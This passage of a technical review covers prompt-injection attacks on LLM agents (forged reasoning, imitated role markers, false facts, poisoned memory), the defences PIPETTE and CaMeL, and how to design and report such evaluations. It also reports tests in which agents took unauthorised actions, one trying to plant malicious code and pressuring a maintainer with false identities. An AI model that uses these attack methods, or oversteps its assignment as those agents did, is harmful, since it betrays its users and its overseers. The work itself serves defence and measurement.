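Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and found 7,132 attack texts that worked. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and found 4,282, although it tried twice as many candidates.

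The researchers trained separate copies of the agent on each collection and tested them on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's, and code then checks the accounts to see which tasks the agent completed. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language model judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

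The test used 40 AgentDojo cases and three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates a chat system's role markers. The other two, TAP and a genetic search that repeatedly mutates its best texts, could make about 250 attempts per case. The table gives the number of cases hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks, then the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack. The last column uses attacks from PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

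| Agent and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 11 of 40; 54.6% | 19 of 40; 60.8% | 8 of 40; 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 of 40; 49.5% | 5 of 40; 53.6% | 1 of 40; 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 10 of 40; 29.9% | 11 of 40; 25.8% | 4 of 40; 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 of 40; 15.5% | 8 of 40; 16.5% | 2 of 40; 29.9% |

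PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large, at 19 cases against 11, and the others are one or two cases. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.1 even for the large gap. The 40 cases also provide less evidence than 40 unrelated cases would, because they contain only 17 different attacker's tasks and all ten Slack cases share one.

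He et al. chose cases in which fixed attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates apply to known weaknesses. Some of RL-Hammer's advantage may also come from its attacks producing a less capable agent. The Qwen agent trained by RL on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 53 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the agent trained on PISmith's attacks completed 59.

PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 texts for Qwen3-4B, and it produced the most robust agent in every row of the table. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* nevertheless uses the heading "The bigger pile lost" for this result.

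### Many wordings of few techniques

He et al. suggest that the agent learned little from the extra successes because both older attackers kept rewording a few techniques. Wen et al.'s results with RL-Hammer support this. When they rewarded it for varied output, it often changed letter case or added irrelevant text.

To test the idea, He and colleagues measured how well the techniques in each collection explained ChatInject's attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or fell, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. A growing collection can't lose techniques it already contains, so a falling score must partly reflect the measurement. The researchers suspect that repeated techniques crowded out rare ones in their analysis. They also haven't checked the scores, which a language model assigns, against human judgement.

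Redundancy explains why PISmith's thousands of extra attacks might not help, but not why the agent trained on them was less robust than the one trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. If the extra attacks were only copies, the two agents should have been about equally robust. Repetition might have made the PISmith-trained agent rely on cues specific to one technique, or the difference might be chance. He et al. don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

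### Rewarding a new technique

PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward when it succeeds in a new way. A language model first describes how each successful text redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software converts the descriptions to embeddings and builds a dictionary D, in which each column represents a basic technique. For a new description x, it looks for weights γ that minimise

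½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁

The first term measures how much of x the known techniques leave unexplained, and the second favours using few of them. This allows one attack to count as a combination, such as claiming that the user's task is finished and disguising the attacker's task as an item on a to-do list. Another language model then rates how fully the best-matching techniques explain the attack. With that rating E between 0 and 1, and S equal to 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, the extra reward is

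S × (1 − E)

A working attack earns 0.1 if known techniques almost fully explain it (E = 0.9) and 0.8 if it is unfamiliar (E = 0.2). A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, so the attacker can't collect rewards for nonsense. The software rebuilds the dictionary during the run so that the attacker can't keep earning the reward for the same discovery.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this reward. PIPETTE's attacker worked on three times as many tasks per training step as the other two, so its collection may have helped partly because its tasks were more varied. Running the same attacker on the same tasks without the extra reward would show how much the reward contributed.

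Google may have reached a similar conclusion about its own testing. According to *AutoPI* (2026), the system that red-teams Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) go further and store strategies in a library that works on new targets without retraining. With about ten queries per case, their system hijacked GPT-5.1 in 53.3% of AgentDojo cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 40.0%.

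### Checking each action against the user's request

PIPETTE also trains the agent to reason through two checks before each tool call. The agent first looks in the latest observation for any attempt to redirect the task, then confirms that each planned call serves a goal the user authorised. For example, an email can supply the amount due on an invoice, but it can't authorise a payment. Nakash and colleagues had found that just telling an agent to reflect on safety did little, whereas PIPETTE rewards the agent during training for carrying out the checks.

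A single reward for the whole task can't show the agent which words led it astray. PIPETTE therefore scores each token y by comparing its probability under two hints, both of which quote the planted text. One hint tells the agent to ignore the text and the other tells it to obey:

score(y) = log(P(y | ignore) / P(y | obey))

Suppose the mailbox assistant begins to call the forwarding tool. If the tool's name has a probability of 0.02 under the first hint and 0.60 under the second, its score is log(0.02/0.60), or −3.4, and training makes the name less likely. A call to open the invoice might have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10 and score +1.6. The hints exist only during training, so the finished agent must act without them.

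He and colleagues added these components one at a time on Qwen3-4B, training with PIPETTE's attacks and testing with ChatInject. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Hijacked | User's task completed under attack | Task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 31.9 | 61.9 |
| Reward for the whole task only | 3.6 | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| Two checks added | 2.4 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| Token scores also added | 1.4 | 58.1 | 64.9 |

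Most of the protection came from training on the attacks. The checks reduced hijacking by only about one point but raised task completion under attack by 11 points, apparently because the agent got better at using the legitimate data around an injection. ChatInject is a fixed attack, so the table doesn't show how much the checks help against an attacker that adapts.

Choi and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck missed most attacks based on false facts. PIPETTE's check probably has the same weakness, but He and colleagues tested it only against attacks containing a request for a different task.

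*Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends checking to stored plans. Its agent can request an inspection of a user's query, a retrieved plan, a proposed action or an observation. The agent decides what looks suspicious enough to inspect, so a forged plan that seems routine could avoid inspection.

### PIPETTE's results on AgentDojo

PIPETTE was tested on AgentDyn against five fixed attacks, with 420 cases each. It reduced the average hijacking rate from 33.29% to 0.48% on Qwen3-4B, from 13.48% to 0.43% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 47.29% to 2.24% on GPT-OSS-20B. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo and shares some of its tools and attacker goals, so the tasks were new but not entirely unfamiliar. With PIPETTE, rates were below 2% on a separate benchmark, Agent Security Bench.

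The search attacks were harder to resist. The next table shows the percentage of the 40 selected cases in which each search succeeded. Meta-SecAlign is a model hardened with a later version of SecAlign. SecOPD trains an agent to act as it would on clean data.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| | PIPETTE | 0 | 2.5 |
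| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None, beyond OpenAI's own training | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 |

PIPETTE did best on every model reported, but the results omit Qwen3-4B, the model in the 19-against-11 comparison, so there is no adaptive result for the complete method on that model. Low rates on Llama also partly reflect its limited ability. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that weaker models were often harder to hijack because they failed to carry out the attacker's task.

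The search was also fairly weak. Its attacking model had four billion parameters and was given no instructions about PIPETTE's defence, although the paper's threat model assumes an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker might forge text that imitates the two checks and approves the malicious call. He and colleagues also did not train a new RL attacker against the hardened agents. That can matter, because *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that a learned attack succeeded 21.88% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, while template attacks on the same model failed completely.

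Without an attack, the hardened agents performed about as well as the originals. Out of 97 tasks, Qwen3-4B went from completing 60 to 63, Llama from 39 to 40, Qwen3.6-27B from 91 to 90 and GPT-OSS-20B from 49 to 48. But under the fixed attacks, the hardened GPT-OSS-20B still completed only 24.19% of users' tasks, about the same as before training. PIPETTE kept it from obeying the attacker, but it still lost track of the user's task.

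### When a filter removes the task as well

A filter can cause the same kind of failure even if it detects every injection. If the mailbox assistant's search returns an invoice and an attacker's email in one observation, a filter that discards the whole observation removes the invoice too. The assistant forwards nothing to the attacker, but it can't report the amount due. Someone who only wants to disrupt the assistant could trigger the filter with an obvious injection.

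With PromptGuard, one such filter, ChatInject hijacked Qwen3-4B in only 0.24% of cases, but the agent completed 16.19% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 31.90% with no defence. PIPETTE's agent completed 58.10% and was hijacked in 1.43% of cases. A test on clean data would have missed PromptGuard's effect on task completion under attack, because the agent with PromptGuard completed 63.92% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent.

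Studies also differ in what they mean by completing a task under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues require the agent to finish the user's task without harmful side effects, while He and colleagues count the user's task as completed even if the agent also obeys the attacker. When attacked using genetic search, SecOPD's agent completed 92.5% of users' tasks and was hijacked in 30%, so both happened in at least 22.5% of cases.

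Yin and colleagues tested seven defences with PISmith on 13 text benchmarks and found none that both resisted attack and preserved ordinary performance. They used Qwen3-4B for all seven, so the trade-off might have been less severe with a stronger model.

### Fixing the plan before reading outside data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, protects agents without relying on the model to recognise an attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planner reads only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages or files but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies security policies before every tool call.

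For the mailbox assistant, the program might search for today's messages, ask the quarantined model for the amount due and put the answer in the summary. A forged thought in an email can fool the quarantined model, but it can't add a forwarding step to a program that is already written. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the same protection applies in multi-agent systems when injected text reaches each agent through a tool result.

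The ChatInject test by He and colleagues is close to a test of forged thoughts, because it imitates role markers, though not necessarily reasoning. The attack succeeded against CaMeL in 0.95% of cases on both small models. Across all five fixed attacks, the success rates against CaMeL were 1.71% on Qwen3-4B and 1.33% on Llama.

False facts are harder to stop because the plan may rely on them. If the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the program includes a payment, and a false account number can send the money to the wrong person. In Choi and colleagues' tests, only CaMeL's strict version stopped every false-data attack. Separating the models wouldn't help much against a false definition of spam, because the quarantined model would still give the wrong verdict.

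In CaMeL, the effect of poisoned memory depends on which model reads it. If the planner reads saved examples before writing its program, the poisoned ones have already entered the trusted part of the system. Treating memory as untrusted data should stop it from adding steps to the program, but the planner then loses the benefit of past experience. These points follow from CaMeL's design, and the ChatInject and false-data tests don't cover them.

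Fixing the plan early also makes some requests difficult. An assistant told to do whatever a manager's email asks can't know the necessary steps until it reads the email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an ordinary agent's. In tests on Qwen3-4B by He and colleagues, the difference was modest without attacks, with CaMeL's agent completing 57.73% of users' tasks and the undefended agent 61.86%. Under the fixed attacks, however, CaMeL's agent completed only 37.05%, compared with 44.48% for the undefended agent.

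### Limits on permissions, code and network access

A developer can also limit what an agent can do after an attack has fooled it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of assessments by the company's AI red team, recommends controls that ordinary software enforces outside the model. The team often defeated safety instructions and reviewing models by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging.

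Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. NVIDIA's red team found agents that held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. It recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the user who calls it. A mailbox assistant that only writes summaries needs no forwarding tool. Without one, a forged thought can't make the assistant forward mail, though it can still lead to a false summary.

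Code execution is difficult to restrict with a list of approved commands, because routine commands that run a project's tests or install a package can also execute an attacker's code. Even an agent that can only write files may alter a settings file that another program later runs. NVIDIA therefore recommends avoiding command-line tools where possible, running any that remain in an isolated environment, and blocking writes outside a workspace from which nothing can execute. Blocking execution would also have closed MemoryGraft's route into memory, which relied on the agent running code from a document, but it wouldn't stop an agent from saving false text through its normal memory tool.

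NVIDIA recommends blocking every outside connection except those the agent's tasks need. These limits slowed the red team and made its attacks less reliable, because the team had to work through the agent instead of connecting directly to the agent's machine. They didn't protect credentials that the agent could read, which the team often extracted through the chat window. NVIDIA advises keeping such secrets out of the agent's reach and issuing short-lived credentials when a task needs them.

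NVIDIA gives no success rates, and most of the agents it examined were connected to chat, where the attacker could talk to them directly. Its account is useful as experience of deployed systems, but it isn't a controlled comparison of attacks with and without each limit. In the table, "argued" marks a conclusion based on how the measure works rather than on success-rate data.

| Measure | Forged thoughts | Poisoned memory | False facts |
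|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed before reading data | Can stop added steps; tested with imitated roles | Can stop added steps if the planner doesn't read the memory; argued | Stops some, or all under strict policies; tested |
| Least privilege | Stops actions outside the agent's permissions; argued | Same protection; argued | Stops some; tested by Choi and colleagues with written tool policies |
| Limits on code execution | Stop or contain malicious commands; argued from field experience | Stop poisoning that needs code, but not ordinary saves; argued | Stop or contain commands from a forged maintainer, but not a mistaken purchase; argued |
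| Limits on network access | Stop uploads to unapproved servers; argued from field experience | Same protection after retrieval; argued | Don't correct the fact, but can block a resulting upload; argued |

Even with network limits, an attacker can sometimes send data out through an approved connection. An assistant that sends email has to reach its mail server, so a rule that approves that server also lets a hijacked assistant email an invoice to a stranger. Stopping that message requires a separate rule about recipients, enforced by software that doesn't rely on the assistant's stated reason for sending it.

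## How to design and report such an evaluation

A developer who adds a recipient rule to the mailbox assistant needs to know whether an attacker can get around it. Suppose the developer wants to test whether forged reasoning in an incoming email can make the assistant try to forward an invoice to a stranger, and whether the rule then stops the message.

Official guidance covers only parts of such a test. The hijacking experiments that NIST updated in December 2025 came from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 on how to define, run and report automated tests of models and agents. NAAIMES (2026), from an international network for AI measurement, excludes red-teaming. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful work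 on comparing attack success rates. Its examples are jailbreaks of chatbots, but tests of agents have the same problems.

### Describe the attacker before the first run

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, α, which depends on what counts as success, the attacker's possible goals and the conditions of the attack. Two measured rates can show which agent is safer only if their αs are comparable and each study measured its own α accurately.

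For the mailbox test, the attacker could be an outsider who sends one email, never sees a reply, and wants the invoice sent to an outside address. The attacker might know the assistant's tools and standing instructions but not what the user will ask for. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of the situation, because someone with a full copy of the model may still know nothing about the victim's inbox. It also assumes that the attacker knows the agent's design, following an old cryptographic principle that a system shouldn't depend on its design staying secret.

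The budget covers how many times the attacker can query a private copy while developing the text and how many emails they can send to the real assistant. Computing time matters too, since some search steps take far longer than others. In the same study, searching for a single text to use on many tasks took about 2.4 hours per run with TAP and 21.9 hours with GCG.

One attack can outscore another because it gets more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which one jailbreak scored 89% and GCG scored 31% on the same Llama 2 model. For each request, the first method sampled 392 replies and kept the most promising, while GCG got a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%.

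The developer should also set aside test cases that the attacker can't use while developing the attack. When TAP was used to search for one text that would work on many tasks, the search used three AgentDojo domains and excluded the fourth, travel booking. Against GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 4.7% of runs across all four domains but in none of the travel runs.

### Controls that isolate the reasoning

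If the assistant forwards the invoice after reading a forged thought, the thought may not be the cause. The request alone might have been enough, or any long passage might have confused the model. Each condition below therefore changes one thing and keeps the inbox and the user's request the same.

| Condition | What the attacker's email contains | What the condition shows |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | An ordinary message | How often the assistant makes the same mistake unprompted |
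| Plain command | A direct request to forward the invoice | Whether the request is enough |
| Command with irrelevant text | The request and filler as long as the forged thought | Whether added length matters |
| Command with harmless forged thought | The request and imitation reasoning about the summary | Whether the mere presence of imitation reasoning matters |
| Command with the argument in plain prose | The request and the attacker's justification, in an ordinary style | Whether the argument works without the imitation |
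| Full attack | The request and imitation reasoning that accepts it | The combined effect |

Suppose the assistant calls the forwarding tool in 20% of runs with the plain command, 22% with filler, 45% with the harmless thought and 60% with the full attack. The full attack raises the rate by 40 points over the plain command, but only 15 of those points depend on the forged thought accepting the request. Someone who compared the full attack only with no attack would have attributed all 60 points to that acceptance.

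Filler needs its own condition because it can change a model's output by itself. Liu and colleagues found that meaningless text changed almost a third of one model's correct spam verdicts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used random text with the same token budget as its GCG strings, and a plain command as a second baseline. On Qwen3-4B, the plain command worked about 25% of the time in the Slack domain and 20% in banking, but almost never in the other two domains. The developer should run the controls in every domain because a baseline from one may not apply to another.

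Another useful check, which AgentDojo includes, is to give the assistant the attacker's task as if the user had requested it. If the assistant can't forward an invoice for its own user, its failure to forward one for an attacker isn't evidence of security.

The simplest attack should also get as many attempts as the sophisticated one. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled a small Llama 2 model 50 times on each of 160 unmodified requests, using a setting that makes replies unusually varied. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best published jailbreak had scored 88% on that model in an earlier study, which used a similar but not identical judge. Much of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of attempts.

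### What to record at each stage

The developer can't determine from a single success rate where an attack failed. The assistant may never have opened the email, or it may have tried to forward the invoice and been blocked by the recipient rule. The developer should record five outcomes separately for every run.

| Outcome | Evidence | Mailbox example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the text | The full input sent to the model | The search returned the email, and the software didn't cut it short |
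| The text entered the trace | The written reasoning | A thought mentions forwarding |
| The plan changed | Planned steps, compared with clean runs | The assistant adds a forwarding step |
| A call followed | The tool name and its arguments | The assistant calls the forwarding tool with the attacker's address |
| Harm followed | The state of the system afterwards | The invoice arrives in the attacker's test inbox |

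Suppose the assistant reads the email in 160 of 200 runs and calls the forwarding tool in 48 of those, and the recipient rule blocks 36 of the calls. The harm rate is 12 in 200, or 6%. But the model chose the attacker's action in 30% of the runs where it read the email, so a mistake in the rule could expose the user to a much larger risk. The report should include this call rate, which describes the model, as well as the harm rate for the whole product.

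These outcomes needn't occur in order. Some of the 48 calls may follow a trace that never mentions forwarding, and a trace may discuss forwarding at length before rejecting it. If the developer counts a call only when the trace also mentions the attack, the count will miss the cases that are hardest to monitor.

Harm can also occur outside the final answer. In a chatbot test, Illendula and colleagues recorded where a model exposed protected customer data. Of 629 runs with a leak, 11.4% leaked in both the reasoning and the answer, and 20.8% leaked only in the reasoning, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed that 20.8%.

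### Why the trace may not reveal the cause

A model's reasoning trace may omit what influenced the model. Illendula and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning traces affected models' answers but the models rarely acknowledged it. Even a trace that repeats the attacker's argument doesn't prove that the argument caused the action, because the plain command alone might have produced the same action.

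To test whether the assistant's thought causally affects its next action, the developer can swap thoughts between runs. They save a run after the assistant has read the attacker's email and written a thought, but before it acts. They then replace the thought with one from a clean run, keep the attacker's email, and sample the next action many times. Finally, they do the reverse, using the clean email and the thought from the attacked run.

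Suppose the assistant forwards the invoice 60% of the time with the attacker's email and its own thought, 20% with the attacker's email and a clean thought, and 2% when both are clean. The attack adds 58 percentage points, and replacing only the thought removes 40 of them. Most of the effect therefore passes through the reasoning trace, while the email causes the other 18 points some other way. The reverse swap, which pairs a clean email with the hijacked thought, may give a different split, since a hijacked thought can be more persuasive when the email that prompted it is still there.

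A transplanted thought may seem out of place, so the control runs should also contain one, taken from a different clean run. The measurement should stop at the next action, because the assistant may later write a new thought about the attacker's email. Testers also need write access to the model's reasoning, which vendors of closed models generally don't allow. Without it, a tester can show that the email changed the action but not that it did so through the reasoning.

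### What to divide by

Suppose the developer runs a new attack on 200 cases and it succeeds in 100.

| Cases counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 100 | 50% |
| The 160 that the assistant handled correctly without an attack | 90 | 56% |
| The 120 in which a plain command failed | 36 | 30% |
| The 80 in which a plain command succeeded | 64 | 80% |

The rate over all cases is the best guide to a user's exposure if the cases resemble real use. Counting only the cases the assistant first handled correctly makes sense when success means a wrong answer, since an attack can't spoil an answer that was already wrong. The 30% shows what the new attack adds where the simple one fails. The 80% comes from cases the tester already knew to be weak, so it is little evidence about the rest. Reporting the counts lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

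Averages over different goals cause a similar problem, because they hide how often each attack succeeds and how much harm it would do. NIST's average of 57% covered five attacker tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Its results by task showed that running a malicious script often succeeded and would have serious consequences, while large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than the email.

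### How much 40 cases can show

An interval gives the range of underlying rates that reasonably fit a result. The usual formula relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate with few cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 100 cases in which intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results.

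For an observed rate p in n cases, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. PIPETTE's 40-case test gave 19 hijacks for one agent and 11 for another. With p = 19/40, the formula gives 0.477 ± 0.148, or about 33% to 63%. With 11 of 40, it gives about 16% to 43%. If an attack fails in all 40 cases, the textbook formula gives an interval of exactly zero, while Wilson's runs from 0% to about 9%. Getting within five points of a rate near 50% takes about 380 cases.

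Two agents can differ in robustness even if their intervals overlap. When both face the same 40 cases, it is better to compare them on the cases where their results differ. If the first agent's 19 losses include all 11 of the second's, the results differ on eight cases, all in the second agent's favor, which gives p ≈ 0.008. If the agents lost entirely different cases, the results differ on 30 cases, split 19 to 11, which gives p ≈ 0.20. The totals are the same either way, so only case-by-case results can distinguish the two situations.

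The right interval also depends on the question. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population they represent. For attacks, the first is how often the assistant fails on these 40 emails, and the second is how often it would fail on emails like them. With n cases and m runs of each, the variance of the estimate for the wider population is

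σ²(between cases)/n + σ²(within cases)/(nm)

Suppose the average rate is 50%, the between-case variance is 0.16 and the within-case variance is 0.09. Running each of 40 cases once gives a standard error of 7.9 points. Running each case 25 times takes 1,000 runs and reduces the standard error only to 6.4 points, while running 160 cases once each reduces it to 4.0. Repeats help much more if the developer cares only about those 40 emails, because 25 runs per email reduce the standard error on that fixed set from 4.7 points to 0.9.

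The formula assumes that cases are independent, but test sets often use the same attacker task in several cases, as PIPETTE's did. If each task appears in four cases and results for the same task have a correlation of 0.5, 40 cases provide about as much information as 16 independent ones.

### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

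1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An agent that looks safe in a single trial could therefore be almost certain to fail against a persistent attacker. But the chance of failure can vary between cases. If one case in ten has a 20% chance per attempt and the others have none, the average is 2%, but 100 attempts will compromise only about 10% of the cases.

In NIST's repeated tests, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had carried the same independent 57% chance, the attack would have succeeded in almost every case, so some cases must have been much harder than others. In practice, attempts can also affect each other. An attacker who sees why one email failed can improve the next, while a mail provider might block the sender after the first few.

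The developer therefore needs to test each case several times. If a case has c successes in n runs, the chance that K of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in ten runs and K = 5, the result is 50%. Averaging this over the cases gives the expected rate for K attempts without assuming that all cases are equally hard. It still treats attempts at the same case as independent, so it can't represent an attacker who learns.

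Reports should say exactly what counts as an attempt. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* gives results for four attempts per case, but each attempt was a separately optimised text that the researchers ran six times. Against GPT-5, the TAP attack succeeded in an average of 4.7% of runs. Four runs at that rate could be expected to compromise at most about 19% of cases, so the reported 30% probably includes every case where at least one of the 24 runs succeeded. A second version of TAP had nearly the same success rate per run, at 4.5%, but compromised only about 14% of cases because its successes were concentrated in fewer of them.

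Union scores, such as UDora's, raise the same issue because they count a case as a success if any setting works. Eight independent settings that each succeed 30% of the time would have a union score of 94%. If the report instead gives the score of the best single setting, the researchers should use practice cases to choose that setting.

Relative gains, like those reported for JailAgent, can make small differences look large. The success rate doubles whether it rises from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%, but the first increase adds 2 successes per 100 cases and the second adds 40. Reporting the two rates being compared, along with the number of cases, avoids this problem.

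### Check the judge

Where possible, software should decide whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the system afterwards, for example by checking whether the invoice reached the test inbox. Many studies use a language model as the judge instead, and its mistakes change the measured rate. If the judge catches a share T of real successes and wrongly reports success in a share F of failures, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

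ASR = Tα + F(1 − α)

The judge's false alarms inflate the measured attack success rate most when the agent is robust. If 2% of attacks succeed and the judge catches all of them but also marks 10% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will be about 12%, and about five in six reported successes will be errors.

A judge can also be equally accurate on two agents and still rank them wrongly. In an example from the same paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge has T = 0.76 and F = 0.16 on the first system, but T = 0.90 and F = 0.30 on the second, the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

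The judge that guided TAP's search missed no successful attacks, but on Qwen3-4B only 52.3% of the successes it predicted were real. On GPT-5 its overall accuracy was much higher, at 85.9%, because most attacks failed and it usually predicted those failures correctly, but only 29.4% of its predicted successes were real. The reported rates came from AgentDojo's checks of the system's state, so the judge's errors affected the search but not those rates.

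Before using a judge's scores, the developer should have people label a random sample of runs for each agent and each type of attack, without knowing which condition a run came from. The sample has to include runs that the judge called failures. With estimates of T and F, the developer can correct the measured rate:

α ≈ (ASR − F) / (T − F)

The correction becomes unstable when T and F are close, and it adds the uncertainty of the labelled sample to that of the test.

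### Let the attacker adapt

Researchers who revise their attacks for a particular target have repeatedly broken published defences that had stopped fixed attacks. The mailbox test should therefore include people, or an automated search, trying to break the recipient rule. The developer freezes the assistant and its defences, explains both to the attackers, and lets the attackers practise on one set of cases. The attacks then run on the reserved cases, with no further changes to either side. A graph of attack success against the number of queries is more informative than a single total, because it shows whether the attackers were still making progress when their budget ran out.

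A weak result may also come from an attacker that isn't working. When GPT-5-mini served as TAP's attacker, about 47% of its searches ended in an empty text or a refusal. Some of the texts included a warning to the target that they were attacks. Changes to the attacker's instructions and the scoring reduced the share to about 23%. Testers should first run the attacker on an undefended agent that it ought to be able to hijack, and they should report failures like the ones above.

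People or software can group the texts by technique, and the report can then show how varied the successes were by giving the number of techniques and the share of successes from the most common one. Illendula and colleagues recommend including texts in the deployed model's own reasoning style, because the style that works varies widely between models. If a defence is trained on attacks, at least one technique should appear only in the final test.

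The report should also show whether the assistant finished the user's work while under attack, by counting the runs with each combination of task outcome and attack outcome. Suppose it gives only separate totals, with the assistant completing 80% of summaries and forwarding the invoice in 10% of runs. The share of runs with a summary and no forwarding could then be anywhere from 70% to 80%. The combined counts also show when a defence stops attacks by making the assistant abandon the task.

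### Keep the test away from real systems

A successful attack can send real messages or run real code, so the test needs fake accounts, invented data and an inbox the developer controls. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, provides the most detailed US advice and is aimed at tests of very capable agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

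The agencies advise giving agents only the access a task requires, using disposable machines, and sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted destinations. Disposable machines also improve the measurement, because a memory saved in one run can't affect the next. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also suggest planting canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

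Testers can't assume that an agent will stay within its assignment, even when no attacker is directing it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary products.

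NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed, and they count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. So if the mailbox assistant forwards the test invoice because of the planted email, that is an experimental result rather than a control incident. But its probing the developer's network to finish its summary may be a control incident, and the developer should stop the test and record it separately.

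### What to disclose and what to hold back

Testers should tell the vendor about a working attack before they publish it, and include the exact attack text, the product version and enough logs to reproduce the result. Agreeing on a publication date prevents the vendor from delaying publication indefinitely, but it doesn't guarantee a fix. Choi and colleagues still knew of no fix months after reporting their attacks.

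Other vendors may need the same warning. NIST reports that in the large public contest, attacks that succeeded on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones. An attack found on one company's most robust model may therefore immediately threaten the customers of several other companies.

The first reason for openness is that it lets others check the results. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. They also found that outsiders usually can't repair a flawed comparison unless the original team kept detailed records. Developers also need realistic attacks to test their own products, and attackers may find the same methods anyway. NIST published its improvements to AgentDojo to support further research on hijacking.

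The argument for limiting the publication of working attacks is that anyone can use one immediately by pasting it into an email, whereas a vendor may need months to retrain a model. Nobody can recall copies of an open model already downloaded. Publication can also spoil the test, because developers can train on the published texts. Keeping some cases private avoids this. In July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data it keeps private.

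Checking a result and reusing an attack require different material, so allowing scrutiny and preventing misuse conflict less than they seem to. Readers can check most of the statistics with the threat model, the controls, the scoring code and a table of every run's outcome, and they can understand the weakness from a description of the technique. They don't need the optimised strings, the forged reasoning that worked best, the attacker's tuned instructions or any real credentials. Testers can share the attack texts privately with vendors and with researchers who need to reproduce the work, and reconsider publishing them once the affected products have changed.

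If a report withholds its attack texts, outsiders have to trust that the texts were what the report claims. An independent team with access to them could re-run a sample and publish its own counts. Withholding is harder to justify for old attacks that are already public and for crude commands that current models reject.

### Reporting checklist

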